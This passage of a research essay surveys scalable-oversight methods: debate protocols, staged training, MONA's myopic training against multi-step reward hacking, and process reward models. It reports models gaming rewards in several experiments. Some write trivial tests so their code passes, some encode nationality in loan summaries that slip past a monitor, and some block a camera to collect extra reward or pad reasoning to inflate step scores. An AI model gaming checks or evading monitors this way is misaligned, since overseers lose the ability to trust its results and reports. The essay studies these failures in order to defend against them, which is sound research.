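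*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into the rules. The opponent can win immediately by showing that an argument is too sensitive to errors in individual subclaims. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and a debater defends a false claim by listing two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. Since no more than half of the papers really do, at least a quarter of those listed don't support the claim, and each random check has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing the lie. If the debater instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, the opponent might have to check all 50 to find an error, so the debater loses because the argument is too sensitive to errors.

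The savings multiply when each subclaim has subclaims of its own. With three levels of 99 subclaims each, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 at every level, a random path finds a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, so finding one takes at most 64 attempts on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

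*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the opponent from debate, because debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful. The paper considers results that stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers behind them are wrong. If a result stays correct despite errors in 10% of the answers, it can be wrong only when more than 10% of the answers are wrong, and 30 random checks will then find an error about 96% of the time. Developers may be able to make results robust in this way by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. The paper cites a proof that no such method works for every task without an opponent, because some results depend on every answer.

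These results suggest that stages should overlap, so that the final answer doesn't depend on every one of them. In a simple chain such as f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), one bad set of extracts can ruin the answer. If several independent searches each produced an answer and the system took the majority view, it could still be right if one search was bad.

The theorems have limits. They assume that a person judges small claims correctly, and in the discussion below his post with Brown-Cohen, Irving acknowledges that systematic human bias could undermine the approach. He also acknowledges that it requires two debaters who know roughly the same things. Barnes replied there that the new protocol does not solve the examples she and Christiano had described. They wanted to distinguish a certain kind of honest argument from obfuscated ones, but the protocol protects the judge by rejecting both. Brown-Cohen and Irving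 agree that nobody knows whether most questions have stable arguments.

Experiments give further reason for caution. Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge, and debate did worse in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges who saw only the debaters' answers, without the arguments, did at least as well as judges in either arrangement. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse an argument that sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this more likely. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that training the debaters might help, but call this speculative.

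### The pull of end-to-end training

Even if people can judge every step, developers may want to train on more than those judgements. Ought favours stages but concedes that end-to-end training could almost always improve a system's score on any one measure. This is because developers who have trained each stage separately can then adjust all the stages together and keep only the changes that improve the final score. The score on the training data can't get worse, and it will usually get better.

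The same adjustments make the stages harder to interpret. A query writer might start writing queries that make little sense to a reader but work well with the stage that selects extracts. Ought expects that the parts would soon make no sense in isolation. In the neural module networks that checked sentences against pictures, the changes that made modules perform more of their intended functions lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, and a company competing on accuracy might not accept even that loss.

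History supports the concession. Researchers in computer vision and language processing began with structured systems and later replaced them with end-to-end ones, which did much better on standard tests. Ought observed in 2022 that OpenAI and DeepMind were better equipped to train on final results than to collect feedback on steps. But if the final measure is flawed, some of the improvement in scores may be reward hacking, and developers who see only the score can't tell how much.

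Ought hoped that advanced staged systems might resist this pressure by themselves. One part would propose changes to the system, and another would reject any change that left a component without a clear job of its own, even if the change raised the final score. In a comment on the post on the forum LessWrong, Ivan Vendrov asked why the people running the system would include such a rule when they would be under strong pressure to improve the final score. Ought admits that this route to stability is narrow, but argues that it may be enough for most systems, rather than all, to be largely staged when AI becomes transformative. Laws on algorithmic transparency could help bring that about.

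Vendrov thinks companies are more likely to keep AI tasks split into stages because doing so is cheap. A company building a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or it could connect a general vision network to a general movement network. The second option may cost much less, because many products can share the cost of training the general networks. This would keep the two stages separate, but it wouldn't ensure that people could understand the data passed between them.

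He also questions whether supervising steps is the best use of limited human attention, and suggests that specifying the desired outcome more carefully might be better. If he knows what outcome a system was trained for and in what environment, he expects to predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. He thinks developers can probably also search automatically for inputs that make a trained system fail, which would make those failures easier to guard against.

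This case is strongest for tasks whose results people can observe quickly and easily. It is weaker for the tasks that interest Ought most, such as predicting a policy's effects over several decades, because the results would arrive too late to be useful. Knowing the training objective is also not enough to predict what a system will do. Someone who knows the cleaning robot's reward still can't tell whether it will clean the office or switch off its camera. Another commenter on *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argued that a system trained only on outcomes, by people with no insight into how it produces them, may fail in conditions that its training did not cover.

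A third commenter worried that people don't know the right process for many tasks, and that prescribing one could limit a model's creativity. For example, an overseer who judged each of AlphaGo's moves by the standards of expert play might have trained it not to make move 37 in its match. Training on judgements of steps therefore discourages some useful inventions along with the hacks, and the loss grows as models become better than their overseers at choosing steps.

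### Sound steps that make an unsound whole

The premise that the whole result is sound if each step is sound is false as stated, because some faults don't belong to any single step. In a literature review, every trial may be well designed and every summary accurate, yet the conclusion may be wrong because journals did not publish the trials that found no effect. A person who checks the trials one at a time can't see this, because the problem is that some trials are missing.

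Ought's film reviews provide a smaller example. One reviewer was excited about a film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. But the main claim in one argument was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had been distributed globally even though China had banned the film. The subclaims described the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, and together they seemed to support the main claim. Judges had to decide whether the main claim followed from the subclaims, and they missed that it didn't. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

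Barnes and Christiano encountered two versions of this problem in debates. In the first, a dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that were misleading as a whole, leaving the opponent no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano responded by adding a question to each round about which answer the claims supported when taken together. In the second, a debater could use a word in one sense early in the debate and another later, so that each step was acceptable on its own. To prevent this, they proposed saving a copy of the debater at each statement, so that the opponent could later ask the copy what it had meant. Developers of staged systems could borrow both ideas by checking how the parts fit together and defining terms at each stage.

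A more accurate version of the premise is that sound steps make a sound whole if the rule for combining them is also sound. The mathematical work on debate assumes this. Li and colleagues require a rule that always gives the correct answer to the main question when it receives correct answers to the subquestions, and people must be able to verify this easily for any division a debater proposes. That may be reasonable for a majority vote on a well-defined set of papers, but it is much less reasonable for a literature review, where someone has to notice what the set leaves out. The stability results can have a similar weakness when they rely on independent pieces of evidence. Independence is a relation between the pieces, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could recognise it.

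### One flawed measure or five

A different objection to stages is that each of them needs its own measure of success, and each measure is another proxy. The footnote about sub-agents in the 2016 paper hinted at this problem, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of its size. Suppose that a system has five stages, and that the measure for each has an independent 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is

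1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23,

or 23%. A single final measure with the same 5% chance would be much safer.

Defenders of stages can reply that a flaw in one stage need not corrupt the result, because a later stage may catch it. If a query writer learns to favour one-sided sources, for instance, the stage that selects extracts might reject them. Suppose later stages catch four out of five such hacks. Each of the first four stages then has a 1% chance of letting a hack through to the result, but the last stage keeps its 5% chance because nothing follows it. The chance that at least one hack reaches the result is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.95), or about 9%.

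| Measures | Hacks that later stages catch | Chance that a hack can reach the result |
|---|---|---|
| One final measure, 5% chance of a flaw | Not applicable | 5% |
| Five stage measures, 5% each | None | 23% |
| Five stage measures, 5% each | Four out of five | 9% |
| Five stage measures, 5% each | All | 5% |
| Five stage measures, 1% each | None | 5% |

On these assumptions, even perfect checking by later stages only reduces the risk to that of a single measure. Stages can lower it further only if their measures are better than the measure of the final result. Better measures are plausible for many tasks, since it is easier to say what makes a study a randomised trial than what makes a literature review good. If the final measure had a 50% chance of an exploitable flaw, five stage measures would be safer as long as each had less than about a 13% chance, even if later stages caught nothing.

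The 23% chance of at least one flaw assumes that flaws in the measures occur independently. If the same overseer or the same model judges every stage, the flaws are likely to occur together. The chance of at least one flaw is then lower, but later stages are also less likely to catch a hack that an earlier stage missed. For example, an overseer who is impressed by confident writing may approve a confident plan, a confident summary and a confident answer.

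Relying on later stages also conflicts with training each stage only on its own job. The stage that selects extracts will not learn to catch one-sided searches unless the developers reward it for doing so. They will then want to use its rejections to improve the query writer. Once they do, the query writer is learning from a later stage's decisions, and it can earn a higher reward by finding one-sided sources that the later stage fails to recognise.

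## When later rewards reach back to earlier stages

When the reward for later work shapes how an earlier stage learns, the earlier stage can learn to set up a reward hack for the later one to complete. In the most direct test of this, reported in *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained language models on two-step tasks in two ways. Ordinary training used the rewards for both steps to train the first step. The alternative trained each step only on its own reward. The feedback was the same in both cases.

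They call the alternative MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because nothing that happens after a step affects the reward for that step. The approval is far-sighted because an overseer can reward a step for seeming likely to help later. The agent can therefore learn to work towards distant goals, but only through steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

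### Hacks that need more than one step

MONA addresses only multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps work together to earn a high reward and none is enough alone. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to, such as a user's reply or the contents of a web page. MONA does not address single-step hacks, in which one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the reply highly.

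Multi-step hacks are often harder to catch. An early step can undermine the checks on a later one, or lead into situations so unfamiliar that people can't tell good behaviour from bad. The usual remedy for reward hacking is to notice it and change the reward, which fails if nobody notices. MONA is meant to work even if the overseer doesn't recognise the hack.

In a forum post about *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah state their assumptions that single actions are easier to evaluate than long plans and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous than multi-step ones. If both hold, a method that leaves only single-step hacks is progress. The first assumption is close to the premise that an overseer can judge a task step by step, so it has the same weaknesses.

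### Three training objectives

Let rₜ be the reward for step t, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's choice at step t to maximise the expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the task. This sum is what teaches an agent to plan, because an action that earns nothing now becomes more likely if it leads to rewards later. Purely myopic training keeps only the first term,

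rₜ,

which is the same as setting γ to zero. This gives the agent no reason to prepare for later steps, so it may fail at long tasks. MONA makes up for this by adding Aₜ, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task:

rₜ + Aₜ.

The overseer must choose Aₜ without seeing the step's outcome. Farquhar and colleagues allow the overseer to read the agent's explanation of its action, consult another model, or spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences. They rule out approval based on the actual result.

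Suppose a model is asked to write tests for a program and then write the best program it can. A judge scores the tests for correctness but ignores whether they cover the whole problem. The program's score is the share of those tests that it passes.

| Strategy | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tests | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trivial tests | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

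Ordinary training with γ = 1 makes trivial tests more likely because they lead to a total reward of 2.0 instead of 1.6. MONA compares only the first-step rewards, which are both 1.0, so the model has no reason to switch to trivial tests. This is a multi-step hack because trivial tests earn extra reward only if the program exploits them, and a program that does almost nothing would fail honest tests.

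MONA gives the model no reason to prefer honest tests either. The two kinds of test tie, so the model may keep its old habits. More accurate approval can break the tie. If the judge notices that the trivial tests cover very little and scores them 0.7, MONA favours honest tests by 1.0 to 0.7. Ordinary training still favours the trivial ones, by 1.7 to 1.6, because their higher later reward outweighs their lower approval. Under ordinary training, then, the final score can still favour the wrong behaviour even when an overseer judges every step well.

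### What the theorem rules out

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this point in Theorem 3.1. When an agent in ordinary training chooses an action, it has an incentive to control every state that follows and every reward from then on. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces and the reward and approval for that action.

An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. The proof represents the task as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. A control incentive over X exists when a chain of arrows runs from an action, through X, to a reward that the agent is trained to maximise for that action. In the programming example, a chain runs from the tests to the program and on to the program's reward. Under MONA, the tests still influence the program's score, but training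 no longer uses that score to judge the tests, so this chain no longer creates a control incentive.

A causal path still runs from the action, through the overseer's opinion, to the approval. In the post series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues use similar diagrams to show that a system with a human rater has an incentive to influence that person, even in a single interaction. A MONA agent therefore has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is, but not to use that step to prepare to deceive the overseer later.

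### Writing tests and then code

The first experiment closely resembled the constructed example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, read a short Python problem and wrote ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. The first model then wrote a program and was scored on passing its own tests, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each kind of training with ten random seeds.

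Ordinary training led to higher scores on the models' own tests than MONA did, but much worse programs, as measured by high-quality tests that the models had never seen. In the transcripts, after about 500 training steps, an ordinary model given a sorting problem wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Later in training, the ordinary model settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same answer.

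Models in both groups sometimes tried trivial tests, but only ordinary training reinforced this behavior. The difference therefore came from the incentives, not from what the models happened to try.

The design made hacking fairly attractive. The length penalty favoured a program that returned its input over one that did some work. The score for the tests also counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program. If the judge gave trivial tests zero, the model in the constructed example would lose only 0.1 on the tests and gain 0.4 on the program. A developer who improved the judge but kept ordinary training might therefore have achieved little.

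The researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, because Gemini was already good at such problems and they wanted to leave room for training to improve it. They acknowledge that this may have affected what the model tried. Without the instruction, ordinary training still produced the hack and MONA still avoided it, but the model learned nothing new from MONA. The judge never received the instruction, so part of MONA's improvement may have come from the judge being more capable than the model.

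### A summary that passed inspection

The second experiment is closer to a staged system with a readable intermediate result. Gemini 1.5 Flash read an invented application for a $5,000 loan and wrote a summary of the relevant facts. It then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. A second copy of the model monitored the summary and penalized any direct or indirect reference to the applicant's nationality.

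The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one cost 1. The best average score without using nationality was therefore

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

They ran each kind of training with five seeds. The MONA models scored about 0.4. The models from ordinary training scored well above that, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The inspected summary had come to carry the forbidden information while passing the monitor.

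The researchers confirmed this by changing the nationality in each application and leaving everything else the same, including which decision counted as correct. The MONA models scored the same as before, as a model that ignored nationality would, but the scores of the ordinarily trained models fell sharply. Nationality was therefore influencing the ordinarily trained models' decisions, and the influence had to pass through the summary because the second step did not receive the application.

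The loan system had separate steps, with a readable summary between them and a monitor that checked the summary. Ordinary training made the monitor ineffective because the reward for the decision also shaped the summary. The MONA models had the same steps and monitor, so the different outcome was due to local training.

### Looking further ahead

Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so the researchers studied longer plans in a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox, based on an example by Stuart Armstrong. An agent moves on a 4×4 grid and can push two boxes towards a hole. The designers want exactly one box in the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it delivers and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. The agent can almost double its reward by blocking the camera's view with one box and then delivering both.

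Here the researchers could set exactly how many steps ahead the training looked, from one (MONA) to all 50 (ordinary training). To simulate approval, they calculated how well an ideal agent would do from each position if it delivered one box and stopped. They then added random errors to represent an imperfect overseer.

With a horizon of one step and perfect approval, the agent delivered one box and left the camera alone. Longer horizons made hacking more common. When the approval contained large errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but the researchers could still find a horizon that gave good results without hacking. With no approval at all, the agent also needed a longer horizon to succeed, although it hacked less than an agent with very unreliable approval.

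In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the more steps ahead training could optimize for without the agent learning to hack. Designers could therefore choose a longer horizon if they knew how many steps the shortest hack required. In practice they won't know this, so they would have to guess cautiously.

The researchers repeated the basic comparison with neural networks and a standard training algorithm, averaging ten runs of each kind, and got the same result. They also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so and learned to deliver a single box. This is evidence that MONA does more than make agents less likely to discover the hack.

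One further experiment was inconclusive because ordinary training produced no stable hack for MONA to prevent. Two language models bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The models tried various ways of cooperating but eventually went back to competing, as they did under MONA.

### How results return through the approval

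Approval can unintentionally reintroduce later rewards, as Farquhar and colleagues showed with a second version of the loan task. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, one that training did not change, rather than to a judge. The copy made the loan decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary.

The hack returned even when the model that made decisions from the summaries was frozen. Freezing it seems safer than ordinary training, because the two models can't adapt to each other. But the frozen model still responded to summaries in consistent ways, so the summary writer learned which summaries led to the highest-scoring decision. Changing the applicants' nationalities again changed the outcomes.

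The formula for end-to-end training explains why. If f₁ writes the summary, f₂ makes the decision and L measures the error of that decision, then approval from the frozen model trains f₁ to reduce

L(f₂(f₁(x))).

This is the end-to-end objective with f₂ held fixed. Freezing the second stage prevents the two stages from adapting to each other, but the first stage still learns from the final result.

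If a summary writer can exploit a frozen model, the hack in the original loan experiment may also have needed only one step. The researchers tested this by giving a frozen model the ordinary models' summaries throughout training. Early on, it earned almost as much from them as the trained models did, which suggests that the first version of the hack needed little coordination. Later, the trained models earned more, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the two steps had learned to work together. This is plausible, but the gap alone doesn't prove it. The MONA models had a similar advantage over the frozen model without hacking, because they had learned to make better decisions from neutral summaries.

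Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help the overseer to finish the task | The agent may learn only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts whether the action will be useful to the agent | The action may only look useful |
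| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a hack to score well and not mention that it is a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulation and uses the score | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | The method is equivalent to ordinary training |

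They expect the second option to be right in many cases and used it in their main experiments. An overseer can often recognise a good plan without being able to devise or carry it out, so this option restricts the agent less than the first. The prediction market is a less obvious problem, because traders who make money by forecasting the final score have no reason to care how the agent achieves it. In the loan task, they might notice nationality in the summary, correctly predict a high score and support the hack.

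### A reproduction with learned approval

The camera experiment used approval calculated from an ideal agent's behaviour, which no real overseer could supply. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) examined what happens when the approval has to be learned.

Heath began with the data Google DeepMind had released from its neural network runs. By the end of ordinary training, the agent hacked 91.5% of the time and did what the designers intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm the original findings, but they don't come from new training. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which doesn't use a neural network.

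For the new part of the study, Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of play. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best of the runs with this learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. None of these runs returned to frequent hacking, and their main problem was that the agent failed to complete the task.

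The gap between 11.9% and 99.9% is weak evidence about learned approval itself. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, while the original experiment used about a million, roughly 650 times as many. Heath also ran most settings only once. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that longer training might produce either competence or hacking.

Heath needed examples of play labelled as hacks to train the second classifier, and overseers may not have such examples. MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise the hack, so a harder test would use an overseer that had learned only what useful progress looks like.

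### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, a model can write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Some models did this during the research. In the final experiments, a penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do it, so this part of the protection came from an ordinary improvement to the reward.

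More precise credit for individual steps does not help if the reward for those steps is wrong. Çağatan and Zhao trained small language models in their text-based test worlds. In the boat race, the models learned to step on and off one arrow, collecting its reward each time without completing a lap. In two of the other worlds, the researchers tried a training method that compares individual actions taken from the same position, but the models failed in the same ways. The models had never tried the better route, so the method had no success to credit. No overseer rewarded promising actions in advance, so this was not a test of MONA, but it does show that much of the guidance toward better actions has to come from the overseer's approval.

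Whether a hack counts as single-step also depends on how designers divide the task. Some of the agents in Luo and colleagues' audit copied official solutions from a project's version history. If each command is a step, an overseer can object when the agent opens the history or when it copies the code. If the whole session is one step, the hack fits inside it and MONA offers no protection. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that an overseer can evaluate each one accurately and no single step can do unacceptable harm. They admit that this may be a severe restriction for very capable systems.

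Even for multi-step hacks, MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Each step of a hack might happen to be the one that looks best to the overseer. An agent might also have acquired its own goals, for example from earlier training, and use a single step to commit itself to a plan that serves them. Nor is a longer horizon always more effective. The researchers constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91. This is one reason they could not prove that myopic training excludes a whole class of hacks.

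*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* similarly concludes that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval, but that myopic training considerably reduces the opportunities for reward hacking.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less of the measured reward than one trained the ordinary way, because MONA doesn't maximise total reward. The lost reward includes what the agent would have earned from useful inventions like AlphaGo's move 37, as well as from hacks.

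The size of the loss depends on the overseer's foresight. Suppose the overseer can correctly predict, after any action, how much reward an expert would collect by taking over from there. A perfectly trained MONA agent then chooses whichever action would be best if the expert did the rest. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent does at least as well as the expert would alone. If the predictions instead describe the best possible way of continuing, the agent's behaviour is also the best possible. These results show that MONA can in principle go beyond imitation, but they don't show how to find an overseer who can make such predictions.

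A commenter on the forum post worried that agents would learn to impress their judges with actions that accomplish nothing. The authors replied with the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. The overseer may mistakenly approve a click on the menu, but can see the history and is likely to approve going back. They expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient rather than useless. They would probably also let the overseer see the immediate effect of each click, which would prevent many simple errors at little risk.

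Another commenter proposed comparing MONA with a system in which the overseer model chooses the actions itself. If that worked as well, MONA's extra training would be pointless. The researchers hadn't run this comparison, but they replied that performance on the real goal had risen during MONA training in both language-model tasks, so the models had learned to do more than they could at the start. In the loan task, the agent and the monitor began as the same model, but the agent also learned from the score for its decisions, so the improvement can't be credited to the monitor's judgement alone.

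### From 2025 to current agents

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and advised more monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

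One of their reasons has since weakened. In early 2025, the authors wrote in the forum discussion that there was little serious reward hacking, and even less that took several steps. By September 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reported that AI agents often cheat and sometimes reason explicitly about how to fool the system that grades them. Wang and colleagues also list multi-step manipulation of evaluators among the hacks that agents now use. But one of MIRI's main examples is writing fixed answers to automated tests, which can happen in a single step. More frequent hacking strengthens the case for MONA only to the extent that the hacks need earlier steps to set up later ones.

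Training on final results is still attractive for long tasks because it doesn't require judging each step. *T1* (2026) trains agents to work in a computer's command line. It passes the final score back across the whole interaction and adds no separate reward for individual turns. Its main defence against reward hacking is to screen out tasks before training begins if agents could exploit them. This can work well for loopholes that developers can find, but MONA was designed to address loopholes they miss.

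Other methods reward individual steps but still take account of results. *TRACE* (2026) adds feedback on each turn to training on outcomes, so agents can learn from useful progress even when they eventually fail. It also describes earlier work that scores a step by how much it changes the probability of reaching a correct answer. By MONA's standard, such a score is still a reward for results, even though it resembles process supervision in scoring every step. A step that sets up a successful hack scores well because it raises the probability of an answer that the grader will accept.

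## Rewarding each step of a model's reasoning

MONA needs an overseer who scores every step, but a large training run can produce millions of solutions, too many for people to read. Developers who want to reward the steps of a language model's reasoning therefore usually train a second model, called a process reward model, to score them. It reads the problem and the solution so far and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. The steps are lines in a chain of thought that one model writes, so only the feedback is split into stages.

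An outcome reward model learns to estimate whether the final answer is right. If the answer is easy to check, developers can compare it with the known correct answer instead of using a reward model.

To rank complete solutions, a process reward model's step scores p₁ to pₙ have to become one number. Developers may multiply them,

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

or take the lowest. Ten steps that each score 0.95 come to about 0.60 by the first rule and 0.95 by the second, so multiplying penalises long solutions. The rule also affects which hacks pay.

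### Right answers and sound reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They counted wrong final answers and, separately, right answers that rested on at least one faulty step. Human raters identified the faulty steps.

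The second kind of error matters for reward hacking because an automatic check of the answer would accept it. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model worked out that he uses 6 masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12.

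| How the model learned | How the researchers chose among its 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
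| Imitation of worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Feedback on steps made little difference to how often the model got the right answer, but rewarding only right answers led to more faulty reasoning behind those answers. The figures in the last column are imprecise because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

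The outcome reward model improved the reasoning surprisingly well, although it was trained only on final answers. Its predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that the finding may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

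*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems, models based on GPT-4 and far more human feedback. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They mostly saw solutions that the current process reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, so their labels exposed its mistakes. In the main test, a model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the process reward model picked one solution per problem. Its choice was right 78.2% of the time, well ahead of an outcome reward model and a majority vote. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

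In this study, feedback on steps did produce more correct answers. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier study to the amount of data. In their experiments, a small amount of process supervision worked about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and more process supervision worked better.

However, they measured only whether the chosen answers were right, not whether the reasoning was sound. They also never trained the model that wrote the solutions against the process reward model. Picking the best of 1,860 attempts is mild optimisation compared with reinforcement learning. Yet on the easiest problems, the outcome reward model chose slightly worse as the number of attempts grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. The process reward model showed no such decline, but it also made mistakes. In one problem, it accepted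 a solution that counted 5 ways for two people to exchange balls of the same colour when there were 10. A model trained with reinforcement learning could learn to exploit mistakes like this.

### Steps that score well and achieve nothing

At first, Lightman and colleagues had labellers extend solutions one step at a time, and some solutions got stuck in endless steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress. The labellers marked these steps as neutral, and the researchers' scoring rule treated neutral steps as good.

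If training rewards a model for the sum of its step scores, the model can increase its reward by adding steps that don't help solve the problem. Five useful steps that score 0.9 each give a total of 4.5. Adding ten restatements of the problem that also score 0.9 each raises the total to 13.5.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found a related hack when they trained models on step scores. In one nine-step solution, the model planned for three steps and then went wrong. The process reward model correctly gave the faulty steps negative scores. But ordinary reinforcement learning is based on the sum of each step's score and the later scores. These sums were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 for the planning steps and negative for every step of the actual solution. Training on such sums taught the model to plan and then stop without solving the problem.

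Their remedy is to judge a solution by its worst step. If rₜ is the score of step t, every step up to and including the worst one receives

min(rₜ, …, rₙ),

and later steps receive nothing. Padding then adds no reward. With summed scores, training collapsed almost at once. With the new rule, it matched training on checked final answers in about 30% as many training steps. Cheng and colleagues also saw models answer in a single step or with nothing at all, which called for other fixes. Their best model came from supplementing the step scores with 10% verifiable rewards, which depend on whether the final answer matches the known one.

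In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three open process reward models, two from the Skywork family and one from the Qwen family, under increasing pressure. Rewording a solution barely changed the scores of the models tested, as it should. But when the researchers paired solutions with unrelated questions, the Qwen model's scores mostly stayed high, while the larger Skywork model's typically fell by about 0.8.

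Next, they searched for short strings of text that raised the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens, typically connectives such as "Therefore" and bits of formatting, raised the smaller Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The larger model's average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the Qwen model's score fell. Tiwari and colleagues think the Qwen model was protected because it gives each solution the score of its worst step.

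That protection failed under reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, using only step scores as rewards. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the researchers attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. Training against Skywork produced elaborate but flawed reasoning, while training against Qwen produced minimal text with too little substance to contain errors. A model that small was unlikely to do well on AIME, so the low accuracy alone proves little. It is more worrying that the scores came close to their maximum without a matching improvement in the answers. Scoring a solution by its worst step stops padding from raising the score, but a nearly empty solution can still score well because it contains no bad steps.

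### DeepSeek's objections

The best-known decision against process reward models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how its developers trained a reasoning model with rewards only for correct final answers and for using the required format. Its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They had tried process reward models early in the project, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises their reasons for giving them up:

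- It is hard to define a small step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A learned judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it complicates the whole process.

The last objection applies to learned reward models whether they score steps or results, and DeepSeek's developers rejected both kinds for reasoning tasks. They used learned models of human preferences for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final phase, because they found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. A fixed rule for checking steps would avoid this objection, though developers would still have to define the steps and know what makes one correct.

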